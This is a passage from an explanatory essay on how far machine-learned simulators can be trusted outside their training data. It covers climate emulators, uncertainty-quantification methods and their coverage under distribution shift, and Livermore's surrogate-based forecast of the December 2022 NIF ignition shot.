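The same family of models gives some reason for optimism. A successor without carbon dioxide as an input did not properly learn the warming trend, but *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that hiding some variables from the network during training and removing the global average improved its results on climate data outside its training set.

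When the training data include simulations of warmer climates, a test on a warm climate may not measure extrapolation. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) warns that a model may already have been trained on the future conditions it is tested on, if they were in the pool of simulations used to develop it. To avoid this, the study trained its models only on historical conditions.

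### How much do built-in laws help?

NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves explicit equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for smaller processes. It is the strongest case for building in physics in these tests. Baxter and colleagues found that all its runs closely followed the observed land warming, and that its response to the sea temperatures was closest to that of the physics-based models.

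Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, warmed the model's seas further, by 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees. Sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 degrees from year to year, so the 3- and 4-degree runs go beyond the conditions it was trained on. Its global temperature, rainfall and main lower-atmosphere winds responded much as they did in seven physics-based models, but its warming and winds higher up differed from theirs. The model's built-in equations seem to have helped most of its response, but not all, carry over to the untested range.

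Other results make the benefit look smaller. DLESyM, which has no equations for the motion of the air, did about as well as the hybrid with 4 degrees of warming. This may be partly because its developers fill in land points with temperatures from the nearby sea, so the extra 4 degrees reached the land through the inputs. Henn and colleagues found that this kind of choice did not explain all the differences between models. The networks that Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested were designed to sit inside physics-based climate models, and the equations around a network do not protect the network's own part from unfamiliar inputs.

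In a smaller experiment, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues replaced the network with formulas for the sunlight and heat reaching the ground. The formulas had only 38 adjustable numbers and lost the least accuracy when the season changed, but they were much less accurate than the networks in the season used for training. A compromise, which used separate networks for clear and cloudy skies and gave each only the relevant inputs, fell between the two on both measures.

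FourCastNet's failure to forecast strong cyclones when it had not trained on them seems to have come more from the lack of examples than from the lack of built-in physical laws. In a real cyclone, the pull of the low pressure at the centre roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre whether or not it had trained on strong storms, yet only the version trained on them could forecast them. They doubted that forcing the network to respect the balance would have made up for the missing storms, but did not test this.

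The benefit of building in physical laws can't be reduced to a single figure, because it depends on which laws the developers include, which conditions change, and how success is measured. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments with warmer seas have no definitive ground truth, so a model "succeeds" by agreeing with physics-based models. Baxter and colleagues report that those models overestimated the warming high above the tropics by almost a factor of two from 1981 to 2014. A hybrid that agrees with them about a warmer world could therefore share their errors, and a learned model that disagrees could occasionally be right.

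### What would settle it

The committee's question would have an answer if a distance calculated before a test could predict the error across different simulators, different systems and real measurements. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues have predicted error this way for one component of a climate model. As a next step, developers could publish the predicted error before anyone sees the result, so that they could not choose whichever measure of distance happened to fit.

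Climate change is gradually providing such a test, as each year moves the climate a little further from the conditions of 1979 to 2014. Some learned models have kept up so far, but three underestimated the average land temperature of 2015 to 2024 by 0.85 to 1.1 degrees. One of these, cBottle, had warmed about as much as ERA5 during the training years, then drifted back towards its old average. If the models that kept up continue to do so for another twenty years, there will be a considerably stronger case for trusting their projections for 2100, but that evidence will be less useful by then.

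Learned ocean models can be tested on past climates without waiting for future ones. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) proposes using mid-Holocene conditions, from about 6,000 years ago, because they are new to the model but not far outside what it has learned. Nobody measured that ocean with instruments, so a detailed comparison has to use a physics-based simulation of it.

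Researchers can only withhold conditions that are on record, so withholding data cannot show how a model will do in unrecorded ones, however good the method. Sun and colleagues could withhold the Category 5 storms and see that the model failed on them because those storms had happened and been measured. Anything that all the records have in common is also true of the withheld ones. If the network trained on the invented aquifer did well on withheld wet years, that would be fair evidence about an even wetter year, but no evidence about pumping, because there was no pumping in the withheld years either.

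## Can a learned simulator tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A learned simulator might still be fairly safe to use in conditions that nobody has recorded if its output came with a reliable warning of likely errors. Most methods for adding one give a range instead of a single number, and state the share of cases, often 95%, in which the true value should fall inside it. Where measurements exist, anyone can check this by counting how often the measured value falls inside the range, a share statisticians call the coverage.

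Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, review the main methods for estimating a learned model's uncertainty. They list five things that can make a model wrong: noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, a badly chosen network and the randomness of training. These are usually so hard to separate that a developer can only estimate their combined effect. Most earlier nuclear studies that used a surrogate to study the uncertainty of a physics program left out the surrogate's own error altogether.

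### Ranges from distance and from disagreement

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs. Its range is narrow close to a measurement and widens with distance. Suppose engineers have measured, without error, how far a beam bends under 10 tonnes. For a load $d$ tonnes away from 10, a common version of the model gives a standard deviation of

$$\sigma(d) = s\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}$$

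Here $s$ is the uncertainty before any measurements, and $\ell$, the length scale, sets how quickly the similarity fades. At 12 tonnes, $\ell = 2$ gives $0.80s$ and $\ell = 10$ gives $0.20s$, so the choice of $\ell$ changes the width of the range fourfold. Software normally estimates $\ell$ from the measurements. If the beam starts to buckle at 11 tonnes, measurements at lower loads may not show it, and the range at 12 will then be far too narrow.

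A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each weight where an ordinary network has a single value. The developers choose the starting distributions, called priors, and training narrows them. To make a prediction, a program draws perhaps 100 networks from the distributions and combines them. If network $m$ predicts $\mu_m$ and estimates the variance of the noise as $v_m$, the total variance is

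$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{variance\ of\ the\ }\mu_m + \mathrm{average\ of\ the\ }v_m$$

The two terms are the epistemic and aleatory parts. Calculating them exactly for a neural network takes too much computing, so developers approximate them. One popular shortcut, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of a single trained network and measures how much its answers vary.

In the invented aquifer example, the simulator trains only on years without pumping, so the data cannot narrow the distribution of any weight attached to pumping. The range it predicts for a pumped aquifer will therefore reflect the developers' prior, whatever that was.

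An ensemble is simpler, and treats the disagreement among separately trained networks as the uncertainty. The five networks that predicted a drag of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 for the wing have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4+1+0+1+4}{4}} \approx 1.6$$

which gives a 95% range of about 97 to 103, well short of the measured 110. The method assumes that networks disagree where they are wrong, but networks with the same structure and the same data can share a mistake. On the aquifer they may even agree perfectly. Many developers use weight decay, a technique that shrinks weights the data do not support, and it would push every network towards ignoring the pumps.

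### Conformal prediction, with nine old errors

Conformal prediction works with any model, because it looks only at the model's past errors. The developer holds back $n$ cases from training, records the size of the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a range that should contain the true value with probability $1-\alpha$, the developer takes the error at position

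$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and adds and subtracts it from each new prediction.

Suppose a network predicts the water level in the aquifer, and its errors in nine held-back years were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 metres. An 80% range uses the error at position $0.8\times(9+1) = 8$ in this list, which is 0.9 metres. If the network predicts 20 metres for next year, the range is 19.1 to 20.9 metres.

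If next year is the same kind of year as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. Eight of those places are no higher than 0.9, so the true level has an 80% chance of falling inside the range. That chance is the same for a bad network, but the range will be wide. A 95% range would need at least 19 held-back years, because the formula calls for the tenth-smallest error when there are only nine.

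When the farmers start to pump at a rate of 10, the real level drops to 10 metres. If the network has learned to ignore pumping, it still predicts 20, and the real level is more than 9 metres outside its range. The range was calculated correctly, but it applies only to years like the nine. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in among the old ones would not change the statistics.

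The guarantee also holds only on average. A range that contains the true value 80% of the time overall can contain it much less often in dry years.

### How often the true value fell inside

Most comparisons of these methods split the data at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, split seven public engineering datasets so that the two differ in ways that matter in practice. For example, they trained models on concrete up to 28 days old and tested them on older concrete, and trained on a power plant's cooler hours and tested on the hottest quarter. Two of the datasets had a change of regime: jet engines with a new kind of fault, and an air-pollution sensor entering its first winter. For an intermediate test, they let the training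 and test data overlap but skewed the test data towards the far end of the range.

They tuned twelve methods using only the training data, as an engineer would have to, and had each produce 95% ranges. These are the results for five of the methods, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Coverage within the training conditions | Coverage with overlap | Coverage in the new conditions | Width in the new conditions, as a share of the spread of all true values |
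|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Conformal, around decision trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal, around a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |

For the eleven of twelve methods that always give a range, coverage fell to between 40% and 75% in the new conditions. Coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets where the models had to extrapolate an input. Lawal and colleagues detected no consistent ranking among the methods, though seven datasets are too few to rule one out.

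The methods failed in different ways. In one dataset, the models predicted how much heating a building needs from features such as its window area, and the training data stopped at 25% glazing. At 40%, the average need was 25.4 units. The decision trees predicted 22.8, the same as at 25%, because a tree's prediction stays constant beyond its last split. The conformal correction could not fix this because it was based on errors for buildings where the trees were accurate. The ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. The Gaussian process fell back towards its overall average and predicted 21.9, with a wider range.

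A Gaussian process is meant to widen its ranges in this way, but the amount of widening was close to arbitrary. On data about wear in a ship's gas turbine, one version covered every true value, but its ranges were twice as wide as the whole spread of values in the dataset, too wide to be useful. When Lawal and colleagues let the training data choose among three versions, coverage fell to 80% on the turbine data and rose from 8% to 48% on the heating data. Across all the methods they tuned, improvements on the training side were unrelated to improvements in the new conditions.

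Developers can also break the conformal guarantee without leaving the training conditions. When Lawal and colleagues drew the held-back jet engine readings at random, many came from engines the model had already trained on. The model's errors were smaller on those engines, so the ranges came out 10 to 30% narrower and coverage on new engines dropped by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Results from other fields are similar. *SteelAgent* (2026) predicts the strength of steel, and its 90% ranges contained the measured strength between 91% and 37.6% of the time, depending on which data its developers held out. The lowest figure came from holding out a whole source of data. The average width of the ranges varied only from 357 to 412 megapascals, so the widths would have given a user little reason to suspect such a difference.

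Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, studied surrogates that replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between atoms. They trained four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 networks, on forms of carbon. On held-out data similar to the training data, the spread of an ensemble's predictions was about the same size as its error. Then they stretched and compressed the crystals by up to 10%. The energy of diamond should rise as it stretches, but the predicted energy levelled off, and most of the reference values lay outside the ensembles' one-standard-deviation bands. In some of the tests, the spread stayed flat or even shrank as the error grew. The training data had included 759 arrangements of diamond's atoms, but they hardly overlapped with those in the test.

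The nuclear review is more encouraging, though it is weaker evidence on this point. Wu and colleagues want a range to cover the promised share of cases, to be no wider than necessary, and to grow where data are missing. They tested several methods on neutron measurements from SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. For two fuel assemblies, the network methods followed the measurements closely, and the ensemble gave the narrowest ranges and dropout the widest. For the control assemblies, they tested the methods on an operating cycle left out of training, but judged that extrapolation had little effect, so the comparison did not really test whether the ranges grow where data are missing.

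### Giving model error its own term

These methods deal with model error only indirectly, through past errors or disagreement. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave it a term of its own. In their method, each measurement $z_i$ is the sum of three parts:

$$z_i = \eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

The simulator's output under conditions $x_i$ is $\eta$, which also depends on unknown inputs $\theta$ that the modeller wants to calibrate. The measurement noise is $\varepsilon_i$. The method adds a term $\delta$ for the model error, which statisticians call the discrepancy. Its shape is unknown, so the method represents it as a Gaussian process and estimates it together with $\theta$. One example used data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia.

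Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested the idea on an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort $x$ into work $y$. The simulator is $y = \beta x$, and the true efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so it actually produces

$$y = \frac{0.65x}{1+0.05x}$$

At an effort of 4, the real output is 2.17, while a frictionless machine would give 2.6. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the estimates of $\beta$ a modeller gets by ignoring the discrepancy and fitting a straight line to measurements at efforts from 0.1 to 4.

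| Number of measurements | Estimate of $\beta$ | Stated uncertainty | Distance from 0.65, in multiples of the stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 5 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 7 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | Infinite |

More data made the modeller more confident in a wrong estimate of the machine's efficiency. With 91 measurements, the fitted line predicts $6\times 0.571 = 3.43$ at an effort of 6, with a 95% range of about 0.14 either way, but the real machine produces 3.0. Using the true efficiency of 0.65 would have made the prediction worse, since $6\times 0.65 = 3.9$.

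When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan added the discrepancy term in its standard form, predictions within the range of the data became accurate and improved with more measurements. The uncertainty range for $\beta$ became much wider and no longer shrank misleadingly, but it still missed 0.65 because the data cannot determine the efficiency and the discrepancy separately. At an effort of 4, an efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of $-0.43$ fits the real output, and so does an efficiency of 0.50 with a discrepancy of $+0.17$. The same is true at every other effort, so no amount of this kind of data can show which efficiency is right.

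Far from the data, the standard term has no information about the discrepancy, so the prediction returns to the calibrated simulator's. At an effort of 20, a simulator with $\beta$ at 0.57 predicts 11.4, but the real machine produces 6.5. The range around the prediction is wider than before, but O'Hagan warns that it may still be too narrow.

Prior knowledge about friction helped the modellers recover the true efficiency. They required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort and to become more negative as effort rises, which anyone who has used a machine would expect. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) repeated the example and also found that the method does well with an informative prior. *The ball-drop model* reports the same pattern for a falling ball. The standard discrepancy term predicts well at times for which there are data, but estimating gravity reliably requires a better-informed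 term.

To extrapolate, the modeller also needs to know how the discrepancy behaves beyond the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". This is even harder with a purely learned simulator, because it has no written equation like $y=\beta x$ in which an engineer could see that friction is missing.

Practical advice on when to include the term has a similar gap. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends including it when the errors left after calibration form a smooth pattern. That is sensible where errors are visible, but O'Hagan points out that even the simple machine needs a lot of data before the curve shows.

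Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026) applied a related approach to surrogates in *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*. They froze a trained network and fitted a Gaussian process to its remaining errors, using the network's internal representation of each shape to judge which cases are alike. On five problems with varying shapes, the resulting uncertainty ranges were about as well calibrated as an ensemble's, took a fraction of the computing, and remained reliable when the shapes changed. This is good evidence that a developer can estimate a surrogate's error relative to its parent simulator, but the estimate doesn't include the parent's own error relative to reality.

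### A warning without a probability

People who use these methods can accept most of this and still defend them. Suppose a network's errors on five cases are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, and its uncertainty estimates are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5. Every estimate is four times too small, so they can't be used as probabilities. But they are in the same order as the errors, so an engineer with time to check only one case could use them to pick the one with the largest error.

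There is some evidence for this defence. In the new conditions tested by Lawal and colleagues, the ensemble's ranges were much too narrow, but they still tended to be wider where the errors were larger (the typical rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect ordering). Another kind of warning doesn't use probabilities. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) gives models of atoms a score that flags cases unlike the training data. Without such a score, a simulation can enter "silent extrapolation", where errors may grow by orders of magnitude and nothing in the output shows it.

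Lawal and colleagues also tested a version of conformal prediction that gives more weight to old cases resembling the new one. If too few old cases are similar, it returns an infinite range, in effect giving no answer. It did this 98% of the time on the five extrapolation datasets, which they consider the right response.

The value of such a warning depends on what the user can do next. With a surrogate, the user can run the parent program on the flagged cases, so even a rough signal saves a lot of work. For a glacier in 2100 or a banned test, nearly every case that matters would be flagged, which would only tell the user that the conditions are new, as they already knew. The signal also cannot be used as the uncertainty in a QMU ratio, because an uncertainty four times too small makes the ratio four times too high.

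The absence of a warning is also weak evidence that a prediction is right. In the air-pollution data, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any single input, but the relation between the sensor's signal and the real level of carbon monoxide had changed. The Gaussian process's coverage fell from at least 93% to between 69% and 74% in the months from December to March. No check on the inputs can detect a change like this, so someone has to measure the outcome. Kurniawan and colleagues' diamond case also weakens the defence, because even the order was unreliable there.

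### Tests that could decide the matter

The defenders would have a much stronger case if the factor of four in the example could be estimated on one region of data and applied to another. Lawal and colleagues did not test this. Developers could do so by withholding two separate regions of data, rescaling the ensemble's ranges on one, and checking how often the rescaled ranges contain the true values on the other. If the same factor worked across several regions and kinds of system, the ranges could serve as usable estimates of uncertainty as well as warnings. If it varied widely, they would be useful only for deciding what to check.

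An international exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency is a suitable place to test whether learned simulators' uncertainty estimates are reliable. Its first phase, on predicting the point at which boiling water stops cooling a hot surface properly, drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions. The second phase will include a major task on the uncertainty of learned models. That task will be most informative if the organisers hold back whole regions of conditions from the training data, then score how wide the models' uncertainty ranges are there and how often they contain the measured value.

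Two other questions matter more for systems with few or no real tests. The first is how many new measurements it takes to restore coverage after conditions change, which Lawal and colleagues consider open. If a handful is enough, a few partial experiments could greatly help a learned simulator. The second is whether physical knowledge can replace those measurements. Lawal and colleagues suggest preferring models whose extrapolations agree with known physical trends, such as water levels falling when farmers pump. Developers could test this on the same seven datasets by checking whether the models that follow the trends also have better coverage beyond the training range.

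## Does a model trained on simulations add evidence or only speed?

Real measurements are scarce where testing is difficult, so developers of learned simulators often add simulated examples to their training data. *Decomposition-Guided Diffusion Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion Prediction* (2026), for instance, introduces a laser fusion dataset with 50,000 simulations and 232 real experiments. A network trained on such a mixture learns mostly from another program's output, and it may add no evidence about the world beyond what that program already provides.

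### What a copy inherits

Herb Lin (2025) of Stanford University gives a sceptical answer in the slides for a talk, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that AI "can't create new facts where none existed before", and that insight into known facts isn't a new fact. He also thinks AI can't handle unknown unknowns any better than people can. It may add errors, because its reasoning is opaque and engineers will probably need new tools to verify and validate it. Lin still expects AI to bring incremental improvements to stockpile stewardship.

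Lin is right about a surrogate trained only on its parent program's output. The ice network of He and colleagues would have matched its parent just as closely if the parent had been wrong about the real glacier. The match therefore gives glaciologists no new reason to trust the parent, and more runs wouldn't either.

Lin also lists conditions that make AI less risky. One is that people can judge its outputs against ground truth "in principle if not in practice". Lin uses this condition to separate questions of fact from guesses about an adversary's intentions, and it does that. But a prediction about a banned test also meets the condition, even though the ban prevents anyone from running the test to check the prediction.

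### What speed takes out of the total error

People who write a program don't know everything that follows from its equations. Suppose a program that simulates a car engine predicts a failed start only when the weather, the battery and the fuel are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If the three vary independently, this happens once in 1,000 runs, so an engineer who can do only 200 runs has an 82% chance of never seeing it. If a surrogate model trained on the program's runs has learned the pattern, it can run a million cases and find about 1,000 failures, and the engineer can then confirm a few of them with the original program.

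The 2009 National Academies committee complained that the weapons laboratories lacked the computing power to sample their uncertain inputs in this way with detailed models. A surrogate largely removes that obstacle, but the parent simulation still has to supply the training examples, and the number of input combinations grows very quickly. Eight inputs with only four values each give $4^8 = 65{,}536$ combinations.

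To see what speed does to the total error, suppose that the real chance of a failed start is 5%. The parent program leaves out the effect of damp, so it would put the chance at 2% if someone could run it forever. A surrogate copies it slightly wrongly and would arrive at 2.3%. The error in any estimate is then

$$\text{estimate} - \text{reality} = \text{sampling error} + \text{copying error} + \text{parent's error}$$

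In percentage points, the three parts are roughly these:

| Part of the error | 200 runs of the parent | A million runs of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error (one standard deviation) | ±1.0 | ±0.01 |
| Copying error | 0 | +0.3 |
| Parent's error | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The surrogate's speed removes nearly all of the sampling error, adds a little to the error in approximating the simulator, and does not change the simulator's error about the real world. The surrogate's user gets an estimate of 2.3% that barely changes between batches of runs, and may feel much surer of it than someone with 200 runs of the original simulator, though it is still 2.7 percentage points too low.

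The 2009 committee listed five things that limit a weapons simulation: missing physics, crudely modeled physics, grids that are too coarse, imprecise input data, and too few experiments to check against. A surrogate helps most with imprecise input data, by showing how much the imprecision affects the results. It can help with coarse grids if the laboratory uses the saved computing time for finer runs of the parent simulation and trains on those. It does not by itself add missing physics, improve crude physics, or supply experiments.

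The committee also worried about circularity. Laboratories use a program to find which inputs matter most, then use the results to decide how to improve that program. In the engine example, a million runs might rank cold weather as the biggest threat, so the engineers would study cold weather and never study damp. A surrogate speeds up this cycle.

### Correcting the copy with experiments

Lin's objection is much weaker when the training includes real experiments. The best-documented examples come from the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, where lasers make a tiny capsule of hydrogen implode so that some of the hydrogen fuses. Livermore physicist Kelli Humbird writes in *Data-driven models for improved preshot predictions of ICF experiments at the NIF* that simulations often disagree with measurements there unless physicists correct them for each type of experiment. Humbird used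 transfer learning, which trains a network on simulations and then adjusts it with data from the few real experiments.

A small invented example shows why combining a simulation with real tests can beat using either alone. A simulation predicts that three designs will release 10, 20 and 40 units of energy. Real tests of the first two release 5 and 10. Someone who has only the tests might guess 15 for the third design, by adding another 5, or 20, by doubling again. The simulation alone gives 40. Together they suggest 20, because the simulation predicts 40 and its first two predictions were twice the measured values. All the new evidence about reality comes from the two tests, and the simulation lets us apply it to an untested design. The combined prediction will be wrong if the factor of two doesn't hold for the third design.

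Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New machine-learning tactic sharpens NIF shot predictions* (2021) reports that Humbird's group cut prediction errors from as much as 110% to less than 7% by adding experimental data.

However, a correction can't add what the parent simulation left out. *Predictive Hydrodynamic Simulations for Laser Direct-drive Implosion Experiments via Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that researchers built to replace a simulation of their implosions at a laser in Shanghai. They report that after they calibrated the rate at which the target absorbs energy, the predicted timing and speed of the implosion came close to the measurements. But they say they can't predict the actual density and temperature distributions until two-dimensional simulations are available.

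Most tests of corrected models use experiments that have already been run. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) describes a surrogate that its developers adjusted with 70% of 300 recorded laser shots and tested on the remaining 90. Its error was 8%, which is low for so few examples. The developers call this a retrospective evaluation and leave forecasts of new shots to future work. As with the jet engine readings, the test may be too easy if shots from the same series appear in both the adjustment and test data.

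### The forecast of December 2022

Livermore's forecast of its first successful ignition experiment is the strongest published case that a surrogate can help produce evidence, because the team made the forecast before the experiment. Ignition here means fusion reactions release more energy than the laser delivers.

Earlier predictions about ignition had been poor. Before NIF was built, physicists expected it to achieve ignition, but *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* reports that over 120 ignition experiments in eight years all failed. By July 2022, according to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022), estimates of the laser energy needed for ignition had reached 5 to 10 megajoules, depending on the model, while NIF's laser delivered about 2 megajoules.

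In August 2021 a shot released a record 1.35 megajoules, but when the laboratory repeated the design, the results varied a great deal. Targets have tiny defects and the laser never fires exactly as planned. The disappointing repeats gave the team a sample of how much these flaws vary from one shot to the next, which simulations could not provide.

In *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2023), Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues describe how the team ran about 30,000 simulations with different combinations of eight inputs. These inputs represented things that can vary or go wrong, such as an uneven implosion. The team then trained a neural network to reproduce the results.

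Next, for each real shot, they searched for the combinations of inputs that would make the surrogate's output match the measurements. The search is Bayesian, like the one for friction maps under a glacier, and it needs about a million evaluations. Running a million hour-long simulations one after another would take 114 years.

The team then combined the results into a single description of what tends to go wrong at the facility. A diagram in their slides shows that it draws on four shots, the record shot and three later ones.

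The last step was to apply this description to a new design, which also used more laser energy. The team might have only two weeks to make a prediction, too short for another 30,000 simulations, so they ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used transfer learning to adapt the surrogate. Kruse, Kur and colleagues say in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations* that they also slightly changed the description of what goes wrong to fit the new design. They then ran that description through the adapted surrogate to get a range of possible energies.

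According to LLNL, the forecast put the chance of ignition at 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the earlier design. It also projected two to three times the energy of the 2021 record. The team showed its graphs to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) reports that on 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the target released 3.1 megajoules.

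### How much one success shows

Ignition itself says little about whether 50% was a good forecast. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for a 50% forecast whether the event happens or not. Relative to someone who had stuck to 17%, the success favours the team by a factor of

$$\frac{0.502}{0.173} \approx 2.9$$

which is worth having. But by the same arithmetic, an enthusiast who had promised ignition with certainty would come out ahead of the team by a factor of two.

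The energy forecast is better evidence because it could have been wrong in more ways. It was two to three times the record, or about 2.7 to 4.1 megajoules, and the result was 3.1. The result also fell within the range that the team had given a 50% probability, near its upper end. If a forecaster's 50% ranges are exactly right, half of the results will fall inside them, and if the ranges are too wide, more than half will.

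The forecast didn't come from the network alone. Spears, a leader of the work, said that Livermore's scientists were already preparing for something to happen when the team finished its analysis. In *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues include experts' prior judgements in their method. So the forecast quantified an existing expectation, with better-supported uncertainty. Humbird said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

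The published estimates have also changed. Kustowski and colleagues gave 48% for the December shot, close to the original figure, but only 7% for the 2021 design instead of 17.3%. When the team published the method in *Science* in 2025, the probability for the December shot was 74%, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. Gizmodo reports that later changes to the model's physics raised its "accuracy" from 50 to 70%, but these figures appear to be probabilities for a single shot, not measures of accuracy.

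The changes may well have improved the model, but the shot can't independently test them because it had already happened. Using 74% instead of 50% lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.07, which would make the forecast look much better than the one the laboratory's leaders saw. Anyone who cites the ignition forecast as evidence for learned simulators should use the 50% figure.

### Forecasts since then

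Later shots matter more than the famous one, and the team has forecast some of them. Kustowski and colleagues say in a talk that further shots at the new laser energy "validated the predictions", but in the abstract they say more cautiously that these experiments "begin to form a validation set".

In 2024 the team extended the method, trained on shots with 1.9 megajoules of laser energy, to shots with 2.2, about 16% more. Humbird, Gaffney and Kur announced these first tests of extrapolation in *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments*, though the abstract gives no results. They wrote that truly predictive models of such experiments were still a challenge. Physicists can often explain a shot afterwards by tuning the uncertain inputs to a simulation, but a forecast requires knowing in advance what will go wrong.

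NIF's results show how hard that is. An improved design released 5 megajoules in one shot and 8.6 in a retest in April 2025. LLNL (2026) attributes the difference to a better target and better laser delivery. Forecasts for such designs therefore must be wide. For one untested design, Kustowski and colleagues gave a 50% range of 2.8 to 7.3 megajoules. Such a wide range may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but a result inside it is weaker evidence for the model.

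These talks and abstracts don't list every forecast with its outcome, so an outsider can't count the misses. That doesn't prove the team has hidden any, but researchers are more likely to describe a success at length, and the December shot was the most celebrated result in the facility's history. If the team had forecast 50%, the method's Brier score would have been the same whether the shot succeeded or failed, but far fewer people would have heard of the method after a failure.

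The next forecasts may be harder to get right because the team now uses the method to choose designs. *Inertial Confinement Fusion on El Capitan*, by Humbird, Kustowski and colleagues, describes a search on one of Livermore's supercomputers for a design that reaches high energy reliably even when the usual things go wrong. Searches like this tend to pick designs that the model overrates. Suppose 100 candidates all have a 60% chance of success, and the model's estimates are typically off by about 10 points in either direction. The best-looking candidate will seem to have a chance of about 85%. A real shot of the chosen design would be a good test because it would check the model where the search is most likely to have exploited its errors.

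### Registering the forecasts first

Lin and the defenders of surrogates would disagree less if the team deposited each forecast with an outside body before the shot, then published all the forecasts with the results. Each deposit would need to include the full range of energies and the model version, so that the team could add forecasts from later versions without replacing the old ones.

NIF fires enough shots for this to work. Kustowski and colleagues estimated about ten full-scale experiments a year, and Humbird has since mentioned a couple of dozen ignition attempts. If the forecasts include 50% ranges, about 10 of 20 results should fall inside them. If the method is overconfident and its ranges catch only 25% of results, about 5 should. If passing requires at least 8 results inside the ranges, a sound method would fail about 13% of the time and the overconfident one would pass about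 10% of the time. One or two years of shots would therefore be enough to expose serious overconfidence, but not slight overconfidence.

The test also needs comparisons, because a good score alone wouldn't show what the simulations contributed. One comparison could be a bell curve fitted to the energies of past shots. Kustowski and colleagues call this the naive approach, and argue that their method also handles several measurements at once and carries over to new designs. If their forecasts of repeated shots were no better than the bell curve's, the simulations would be adding little there. A new design has no past shots to fit, so the fair comparison is a physics program without the learned part. One is already available. Haines, Kritcher and colleagues write in *Pre-shot predictions and post-shot analysis of high yield implosions* that a Los Alamos program now forecasts many NIF shots alongside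 Livermore's forecasts.

Success in such a contest would show that combining simulations with experiments gives better forecasts than either alone. It would be weaker support for the weapons laboratories' plan to fill gaps in their data with simulated examples, because the method learned what goes wrong from repeated tests of a single design, and the laboratories never ran a long series of identical nuclear tests.

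NIF may at least provide a test well outside the conditions already measured. LLNL plans to raise the laser's maximum energy to 2.6 megajoules, which it thinks could make fusion yields above 30 megajoules possible, more than three times the 8.6 megajoules of April 2025. Kustowski and colleagues have suggested using their predictions to help decide on upgrades, and their simulations indicate that performance might level off after an upgrade. If the team registered a forecast for the upgraded laser now, it would commit itself, years in advance, to predictions for energies that nobody has reached.

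## How far can the remaining human judgement be checked?

The weapons laboratories and their critics disagree about long tails, old tests and the word "valid", but none of them expects a calculation to be enough without expert judgement. In 2009 the National Academies committee found that QMU "cannot be reduced to a black box of mathematical formulas". A learned simulator requires more judgement, because somebody also has to decide whether its training data cover the case. Anyone who relies on a prediction about an untested system therefore relies partly on the people who vouch for it, so it is reasonable to ask how often those people have been wrong.

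### A guess of one in fifty

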